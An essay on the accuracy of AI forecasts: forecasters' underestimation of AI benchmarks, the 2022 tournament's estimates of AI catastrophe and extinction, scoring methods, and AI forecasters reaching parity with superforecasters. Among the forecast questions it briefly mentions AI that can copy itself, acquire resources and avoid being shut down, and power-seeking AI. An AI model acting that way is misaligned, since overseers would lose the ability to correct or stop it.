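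The error in the AI Digest volunteers' forecast of company revenue is easier to divide between outdated data and underestimated growth, because the outcome is known. Actual revenue was 1.9 times their forecast. The outdated starting figure in the survey accounts for a factor of 1.36. The other factor of 1.40 comes from growth, since revenue grew 4.75-fold while the median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth. If the volunteers relied on the starting figure they were given, outdated data caused roughly half of the error.

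Outdated figures don't always produce low forecasts. Some volunteers worked from a SWE-bench score of 55% when o3 had already reached 71.7%, and the group's forecast was still too high. But outdated figures are the easiest cause of underestimation to fix, because an organiser can supply current ones. Practice on calibration quizzes would not have corrected a number printed in the survey.

### Knowledge of the field

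The experts' better forecasts in the 2022 tournament suggest that technical knowledge helped. Sempere quotes the writer Dan Luu's review of past futurists, which found that the relatively accurate ones knew their subjects deeply and tended to learn from their mistakes. The inaccurate ones often applied a few big ideas to everything.

Knowledge of AI hasn't reliably been enough to forecast its progress well. The AI researchers surveyed in 2022 expected many milestones much later than they happened, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites Steinhardt's contests for the claim that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. Expertise in a related field may not help much either. Epoch AI mentions a 2025 study in which both superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much language models would help people with biological work.

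Sempere suspects a deeper problem, which is that forecasters can't give a sensible probability to a future that never occurred to them. His example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on the dangers of AI for years and still failed to foresee the rise of large language models. Forecasters can widen their range for a number such as a benchmark score, but they still wouldn't know which unforeseen kind of system to prepare for.

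Of these causes, forecasters' use of old figures and their expectation of slowdowns have the most direct evidence, because forecasters wrote down their numbers and reasons. Political habits are a plausible cause, but the evidence for them comes mostly from comparing groups of people who differ in many other ways.

### The case that nothing is wrong

There may be nothing for these explanations to explain. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail, but he reports that some experts see no problem, and there is a good case for their view.

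There have been few separate surprises from which to judge forecasters' calibration. If the three benchmark results in the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 740 chance of all three coming out so high, which would be strong evidence of poor calibration. But the scores may rise and fall together because they all depend on the same language models. In that case the chance could be as high as 1 in 14, and well-calibrated forecasters see surprises of that size quite often.

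Lists of forecasts that AI has already beaten also make forecasters look worse than they are, because many questions are still open.

Forecasters have also overestimated change. They expected too much of climate technology, and the AI Digest volunteers expected public concern about technology to grow much faster than it did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%.

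Company leaders have expected AI to progress faster than it did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one of five settled predictions as correct, the one about the Olympiad gold medal. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most prominent public predictions, which are likely to be more extreme than most, so the score is weak evidence of leaders' usual accuracy. Todd thinks the leaders' predictions were only a little too fast.

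Collective forecasts also have a good record in general. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms, in which the forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened. But the analysis found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, so a good overall record doesn't rule out a poor one on a particular subject.

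The argument about shared causes is strong, so a dozen missed benchmarks shouldn't be treated as a dozen separate failures. Errors in the other direction are weaker evidence. Too much optimism about climate technology is evidence against a general habit of expecting no change, but it doesn't show that the same people's forecasts of AI capabilities were unbiased. The scenario writers and company leaders are different people from the superforecasters, and company leaders have reasons to promise a lot. These cases show that forecasters don't all share one bias, but skilled generalists could still have underestimated what AI could do.

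### Telling bias from bad luck

Results from more years would help show whether forecasters were biased or just unlucky. More benchmarks from the same year would help little, since one new model can raise scores on all of them. If forecasters are well centred, a year's results should exceed their median forecast about half the time. By luck alone, results would exceed the median four years in a row one time in 16, and seven years in a row one time in 128. Forecasters have had about four such rounds since 2022, and not every result exceeded the median. In June 2023, the MATH score was slightly below Steinhardt's own median.

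Results on questions whose outcomes have different causes would be more informative than results on another AI benchmark. The 2022 tournament has a second set of questions that resolves in 2030, including US spending on computer research and development, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. If superforecasters' forecasts are too low for AI capabilities but about right for these, they probably have a specific problem with AI progress. Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts, but a single result would prove little.

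Experiments could test the proposed causes more quickly. An organiser could randomly split forecasters into two groups and show one group past scores on an ordinary chart and the other the same scores in log-odds. Another experiment could give one group current figures and the other figures from four months earlier. If the log-odds chart or the newer figures made forecasts more accurate, that would identify both a cause and a remedy. The groups would have to forecast several benchmarks over several years, because a remedy that merely raised everyone's forecasts might look good by luck in any single year.

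### After the first miss

People who learn that their forecasts were too low usually raise them. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament raised theirs between stages, but not by enough. Steinhardt's paid forecasters did well on only one of the two main benchmarks in their second year.

The LEAP panel has the clearest before-and-after figures. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. On this scale, credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the average ratings of people who answered both times.

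| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and closed roughly half the gap between the two groups. But 74% of the panel stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than one level. Nobody will know until 2040 whether the new ratings are more accurate, and closer agreement with experts doesn't prove that they are. AI almost reached the superforecasters' end-of-2026 forecast for software tasks before the same spring survey closed.

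Predictions of when AI will match top human forecasters provide another check. ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025), which introduced an update to the benchmark, contrasted Silver's view that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters with the economist Tyler Cowen's guess of one or two years. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

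By that summer, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched superforecasters. Of the three groups, superforecasters had predicted the earliest date for AI to beat humans, which might mean they had learned from earlier misses. They also knew the test well. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), written by the company that employs many of them, says several expected an early win because of the test's design. For example, so many AI systems were entering that one would eventually win by chance. The institute says its results fit parity better than a clear AI lead, so the forecasts of AI beating humans haven't strictly failed yet, but AI got close well before even the superforecasters' date.

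Todd believes he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. But he is judging himself on a few questions, and he may now have overestimated the annual revenue of leading AI companies, which he predicted would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

Performance feedback such as "your forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low" could correct a badly centred forecast, which practice at widening ranges can't do. But the feedback would need to be specific to one kind of question, because forecasters who generalise from a past miss risk overshooting. If the AI Digest volunteers had simply been told to expect more from AI, their forecasts would have been more accurate on revenue and Cybench but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified and public concern.

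Even specific feedback can go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had good evidence that AI was progressing more slowly than their scenario predicted. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called the current acceleration "very unexpected". METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. On that estimate, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the rest of the team, had given only a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's best human researchers before 2029. By November, the whole team expected this in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

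## Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Forecasters who misjudge the pace of AI can find out within months and revise their forecasts, but they can't get that kind of feedback on a forecast of human extinction. If extinction happens, no one will be left to score the forecast, and if it doesn't, almost any low probability will look reasonable. So researchers have tried several other ways to tell good estimates from bad ones.

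### The 2022 estimates

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000. Hadshar's write-up of the results with the Forecasting Research Institute gives the median answers.

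| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of human extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', but the two groups' forecasts overlap. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, note that a quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median. Another quarter gave 12% or more.

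The two groups also expected advanced AI at different times, but that explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that by 2070 there would be artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as much. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

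Four months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, hardly changed anyone's mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when no result was likely to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and they overestimated how worried others were. The extreme long-range forecasts alone could also reflect a sincere belief that the danger will come late.

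Participants also blame the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, they describe working in teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting a week or more for replies. One reader points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Recruitment may also have widened the gap. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about existential risk. The experts' median therefore partly reflects whom the organisers recruited.

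People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, much as Bornstein and Zickafoose's students carried their level of confidence from one subject to another. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from a general view of how fragile the world is, or from a habit of choosing large or small numbers.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

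When 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on them with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so accuracy on these questions offers little basis for choosing between the groups' risk estimates.

Within this tournament, people with better forecasting records gave neither lower nor higher estimates of extinction risk. This counts against a common argument for the lower figure, that superforecasters' better records make them more trustworthy about extinction too, but it doesn't support the higher figure either.

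But the test could easily have missed a real link. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance. Scores on 38 questions also depend a lot on luck, which makes any correlation with skill look weaker than it is. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would appear as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which is barely detectable. The 38 results were also not fully independent, since several depended on the same language models.

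The participants' skill may also have varied too little to explain much of their disagreement, even if skill matters a great deal among people in general. Nearly all of them were specialists or proven forecasters, and the best and worst groups were almost equally accurate, although individuals will have differed more than the group averages did.

Opposite effects could also have cancelled out, since expecting rapid change made forecasts more accurate on AI benchmarks but less accurate on climate technology. A separate correlation for AI questions would be more relevant, but it would be based on only a few results.

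Even a strong correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk would be hard to interpret. Someone who assumes that the world changes slowly will score well in quiet years and will also give a low probability of extinction. Her record would show that the assumption usually works. Forecasters who are more worried about AI and those who are less worried already accept that, but they disagree about whether AI is an exception.

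### What a quiet century would prove

The superforecasters gave a 99.62% chance that AI would not wipe out humanity by 2100, and the experts gave 97%. If humanity does survive AI until then, the outcome will favour the superforecasters by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right would then be 50.7% sure that the superforecasters were.

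| Forecasts compared | If nothing happens, the lower one gains by | If it happens, the higher one gains by |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, 0.38% or 3% | 1.03 | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe by 2100, 2.13% or 12% | 1.11 | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe by 2030, 0.01% or 0.35% | 1.003 | 35 |

A disaster would provide far more evidence than a quiet century, but by then the information would be of little use.

To reach odds of 20 to 1 between 0.38% and 3%, we would need many independent trials, such as separate worlds that each develop AI once. If no world suffered extinction, it would take 113 of them, because 1.027 multiplied by itself 113 times is about 20. But even a risk of 0.38% would occasionally produce an extinction, and each one would count against the lower figure. The average evidence per trial, on a logarithmic scale, is

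p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where p is the true probability and q is the rival estimate. If 0.38% is true, this comes to 0.0187. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so it would take about 160 trials on average to build up that much evidence. If 3% is true, each trial provides 0.0361, and about 83 would be enough. We have one world.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record on other rare events wouldn't reveal the most important mistake, which is greatly overestimating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. If each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, we would need about a hundred million events to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead on a logarithmic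 score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

These numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters get different events, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If both forecast the same events, their forecasts differ only on events with probabilities below 1%, and roughly 100,000 events are enough to tell them apart with either score. If an organiser asked only about events below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Scoring could therefore detect exaggerated small risks, in principle, in a field such as insurance that has thousands of rare events to count. But someone who had proved her skill there would still have to carry it over to AI.

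### Why modesty can mislead

Ordinary calibration training could make forecasts of very rare events worse. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal gives the example of a man asked to estimate the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption within 50 years. He knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that it won't erupt, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is roughly 700 times too high. Yet he followed the advice taught in quiz-based calibration courses, which is to avoid extreme probabilities on unfamiliar subjects.

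Some modesty is warranted in these estimates, because the reasoning behind a tiny number may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster's analysis gives a risk of one in a million, but she thinks there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly mistaken, in which case the risk would be 5%. Her overall estimate should be about 0.05%, which is 500 times what her analysis gave. She reached this figure by considering how the analysis could fail and how high the risk would be if it did, rather than by moving her answer towards 50%.

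*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes training for forecasting existential risks. Participants would practise on simulated worlds, giving probabilities below 1% and learning to tell stable systems from ones that can run out of control. They would also practise on several subjects, such as climate, pandemics and nuclear deterrence, to help the skill transfer, which the researchers expect to be hard.

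They also recommend a logarithmic score, which gives a forecaster an infinite penalty if something she called impossible happens. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this encourages people to report the high end of their range. But a forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets her best expected score by reporting the average, 0.505%, under either the logarithmic or the Brier score. That average is the probability her beliefs imply, even though it looks close to her high figure.

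Organisers can check forecasts for logical consistency before the outcomes are known, although consistent forecasts can still all be wrong. For example, a forecaster who gives war a lower chance over three years than in one of those years has made a mistake, whether or not war breaks out. The superforecasters' medians pass a simple check of this kind. Their figures for extinction from AI, nuclear war, engineered and natural diseases, and other natural causes add up to about 0.47%, less than the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Medians don't have to add up exactly, but the difference suggests that the superforecasters left a lot of room for unlisted causes.

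### Predicting other forecasters

Another approach is to score people on how well they predict each other's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends recruiting people with strong forecasting records and dividing them into separate groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes.

They use an example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, to explain why this might produce honest estimates. The three win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling, and all three believe that careful modelling leads to the same answer, then Bob and Charlie can win only by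 doing it too.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment that supports the idea that the prize makes people try. Researchers randomly assigned 1,284 people, who did ten forecasting tasks, to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against the outcome, or no reward for accuracy. Both rewarded groups were more accurate than the unrewarded group. People under reciprocal scoring were slightly less accurate than those under ordinary scoring, but the difference could be due to chance, and they spent as much time and consulted as many sources.

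However, these tasks had answers, so careful research would tend to lead everyone towards the truth. In another study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. They largely agreed, and Karger, Monrad and colleagues think the forecasters' ranking of the policies holds up well in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under different policies, so this study demonstrates the method without measuring its accuracy.

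The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its questions about years after 2030. The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, as Hadshar's figures for 2100 show.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | Everyone | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |
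| Catastrophe | AI experts | 12% | 3% |

This is only weak evidence for the lower estimates, because the best fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also did better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may know each other's views, since they are a small community that has spent years discussing forecasts.

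Hadshar also mentions evidence that people who predict others well tend to be accurate on short-range questions. That could justify trusting their low estimates if accurate people generally gave low estimates, but the 38 resolved questions, a more direct test, showed no link between accuracy and low estimates.

Reciprocal scoring also can't detect an error that everyone shares. The superforecasters as a group expected far too little progress on AI benchmarks, so anyone rewarded for predicting their median on those questions would have scored best with a number that was much too low. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament's published medians are now an obvious starting point for anyone guessing what others will say, so later tournaments could show more agreement without any new evidence.

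### Looking for questions that would change minds

In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute held a smaller and more intensive debate, described in its 2024 report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote and talked on video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

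The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but little of that drop was due to debate. Six people in the worried group lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

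Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of their disagreement. Both also thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. But the sceptics doubted long theoretical arguments and started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that many species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

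Participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

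The sceptics' answers help explain why the effect is so small. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says that the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. It would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. For their probabilities to be consistent, the absence of such a finding, which they considered about 99% likely, would have to lower their estimate only slightly, to about 0.09%.

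Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, and many about its capabilities, were not strong cruxes. So even very accurate forecasts of AI progress may do little to persuade either side about extinction.

The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. At a constant annual risk, the sceptics' 30% would mean nearly 3% by 2100, far above the 0.12% they gave for an existential catastrophe by then. The figures are consistent because the longer list includes less severe outcomes and because the sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future much later, with a median date of 2450 compared with the worried group's 2045.

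Timing may therefore explain much of the disagreement. Events could show one side to be wrong about timing before any catastrophe occurred, although the participants didn't expect to learn much by 2030.

### A biological capability that came early

Forecasts of biological risk show how an error about timing affects an estimate of risk. For a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and skilled forecasters about the danger that language models could help people cause epidemics. The forecasters expected AI to reach an important biological capability in the future, but it had already done so.

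Suppose a forecaster puts the yearly risk of a terrible epidemic at 1% if AI lacks a particular capability and 5% if AI has it. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has the capability this year, her overall estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. When she learns that AI already has it, her estimate should rise to 5%, even though she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous the capability is.

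Splitting a forecast into parts like this lets people check some of it early. The study found that forecasters were wrong about when the capability would arrive, but it did not test whether they were right about how much the capability would add to the risk. Judging that would require comparing how often epidemics happen with and without the capability, which is difficult because such events are rare.

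Splitting a forecast into more parts also gives errors more chances to build up. Hadshar reports that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith combined probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40% and 65% for the steps leading to a disaster from power-seeking AI, which gives about 14%. Raising each probability by ten percentage points would give 25%, and lowering each by ten would give 6%. Steps can also depend on each other in ways that a forecaster overlooks. As titotal recalls, Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate who has survived several stages is probably stronger than Silver first thought, so his chance of surviving the next one should be above 50%.

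### Percentages or odds

How a survey asks for a probability can affect the answer more than who is asked. titotal reports that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about extinction by 2100, then asked members of the same sample again, this time giving them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asking them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

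| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 2% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds. These medians differ by a factor of 600,000, so at least one must be far off. People who think extinction is possible but very unlikely may say 2% because percentages usually run from 1 to 100, and "1 in 30 million" because odds remind them of lotteries. By comparison, the estimates of superforecasters and experts differed by a factor of eight.

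The institute changed two things at once, the answer scale and the examples, so nobody knows which had more effect. It could find out by randomly assigning people to four groups that use one scale or the other, with or without examples. The examples should also include common events, because a list of only rare ones may push answers down.

Nobody has reported the same test on superforecasters or AI experts. One of the institute's employees expects a smaller effect on them, because most experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect on the public was so large that even a small part of it would matter. If superforecasters' estimates fell by only a factor of a thousand, 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. Karger says researchers don't yet know how to elicit very low probabilities, and that the tournament's numbers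 could be too high or too low.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event closely resembles extinction caused by AI. She can calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. Or she can rely on her own judgement and point to her record, but a good record of forecasting elections doesn't show that she can judge this risk.

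They also argue that governments have to justify restrictions to those they burden, such as companies that want to release AI models openly, and that a number nobody can explain isn't a good enough reason. They suspect the estimates are too high as well, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

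They still think forecasts of AI benchmarks or economic effects can be useful, because forecasters can build a track record on them.

In reply, Hickman argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that policymakers can't avoid forecasts. Hickman worked at Metaculus and, before that, at the Forecasting Research Institute. When Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, they are also making a forecast, though without a number. A reader of their essay similarly argues that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions, it is also too uncertain to justify confidence that restrictions would do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but doesn't reduce the risk.

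Hickman also values changes in a forecast over time. The Metaculus community gave a 34% chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers gave contradictory signals. But Metaculus users could follow troop movements and soon learned whether Russia would invade. When estimates of the risk of extinction from AI change, forecasters may be unable to tell whether the estimates have become more accurate.

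Another of Hickman's examples shows that tiny probabilities are hard to estimate and that writing them down helps. Someone gives AI extinction a one-in-a-million chance. She also gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and says such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because the last two imply at least a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction, ten times her original estimate. If she had said only that extinction was "very unlikely" and that an attack would make her "more concerned", nobody could have found the mistake.

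Karger defends publishing the estimates on more modest grounds. People debating AI policy already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but they rarely say how large they think it is. Published estimates let them see where they disagree, much as regular surveys of inflation forecasts have done since the 1960s. This use doesn't require the estimates to be accurate. On the evidence so far, it is easier to defend than treating either 0.38% or 3% as a measurement of the risk.

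Whether the difference between those two figures matters depends on the decision. Both groups in the tournament generally gave AI the largest share when they divided extra money or researchers among several risks. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought the same policies were appropriate whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. Either estimate may be enough to justify cheap precautions, such as testing models for dangerous abilities.

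The case for an expensive measure can depend on which estimate is used. Suppose a ban on some kinds of AI research would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and a government would accept the ban only if it reduced the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The ban would reduce a 3% risk by 0.3 points, which is enough, but would reduce a 0.38% risk by only 0.038 points. Nobody can say which estimate is closer to the truth, so the government would need reasons for the ban that don't depend on choosing between them.

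## Whether forecasting skill in AI systems carries over

AI systems now answer ordinary forecasting questions about as well as the best human forecasters. Researchers can retrain a system, or ask it the same question many times with different information, so transfer is much easier to test in AI systems than in superforecasters.

### Level with the best people on ordinary questions

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates filled with published figures, such as share prices. Market questions come from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and often need judgment about one-off events. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. By July, a system from the company Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI system had done before.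 Across both kinds of question, the gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.41).

Metaculus runs FutureEval, which compares automated forecasters ("bots") with ten professionals it picks for their track records. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team scores 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened, so zero is a tie. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the spring season, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) adds the summer.

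| Season | Bot team's average score | Probability bots gave to the outcomes, compared with professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The professionals' lead was statistically clear in three of the first four seasons, but chance could easily explain both of their leads in 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer.

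The Metaculus Cup, an open contest, ranks people and bots together. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot from Preseen, a company de Neufville works with, came third in the spring contest. In August, partway through the summer contest, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville compares these contests to exhibition matches.

Metaculus's professionals were very slightly ahead of the bots, while a bot led the Cup and another beat superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions. These results are all compatible with a tie, but the human opponents differed. ForecastBench's superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from those forecasts. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss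 and revise. The company sells human forecasts, but its objection is reasonable, since teamwork and updating were both associated with better scores in the IARPA tournament. Metaculus's professionals make new forecasts each season and can see each other's, so FutureEval is better evidence of parity.

Some systems may also be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the current price, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it by more than luck could explain. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system that mostly repeats a well-informed crowd would lose its advantage on a question that no crowd has answered.

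Forecasters can also tie because nobody could have done much better. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that most events people care about are nearly as unpredictable as next month's weather. If the stronger team has a 60% chance of winning a match, the best possible forecast, 60%, has an expected Brier score of 0.24, against 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. A test with many such questions would make real differences in skill hard to detect.

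### How a system arrives at a probability

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model search the news separately, use what they find to choose further searches, and each give a probability. The answers vary a lot from run to run, because one copy may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate. Averaging them helped a great deal. Asking another model to pick the best answer worked less well, because that model gave outliers too much weight. In the final design, a supervising model instead looks for disagreements and runs more searches to settle them.

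Alur and colleagues found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%, for example 60% for an event that deserves 85%. To correct this, the system's last step multiplies the log-odds by a factor greater than 1. A factor of 1.5 would turn 60% into 65%, 80% into 89% and 10% into 4%. This moves forecasts away from 50%, the opposite of what most calibration courses teach.

Whether forecasts should be made more or less extreme depends on the task. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which language models' forecasts were overconfident, and making those forecasts more extreme would make them worse. Kelly and Mandel's analysts were also overconfident.

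Dai and colleagues built a more flexible correction by training a small language model on 7,824 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The model takes a question and another model's forecast and gives a revised probability. It learned from the outcomes and from how much human forecasters had agreed. It generally improved both calibration and discrimination, and it showed near transfer by also helping on questions from Kalshi, a market it had not trained on.

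### Practice on 50,000 questions

Developers can also train the forecaster itself. Training to improve reasoning often rewards models only for right answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that such training can worsen calibration, because it penalizes a confident mistake no more than a cautious one.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, added a reward for calibration. Their model gives the most likely answer to a question, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister, and a probability q that the answer is right. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, so at 70% it would be 0.91 or −0.49. If the true chance of being right is c, the expected reward is highest when the model reports q = c, and it then equals c².

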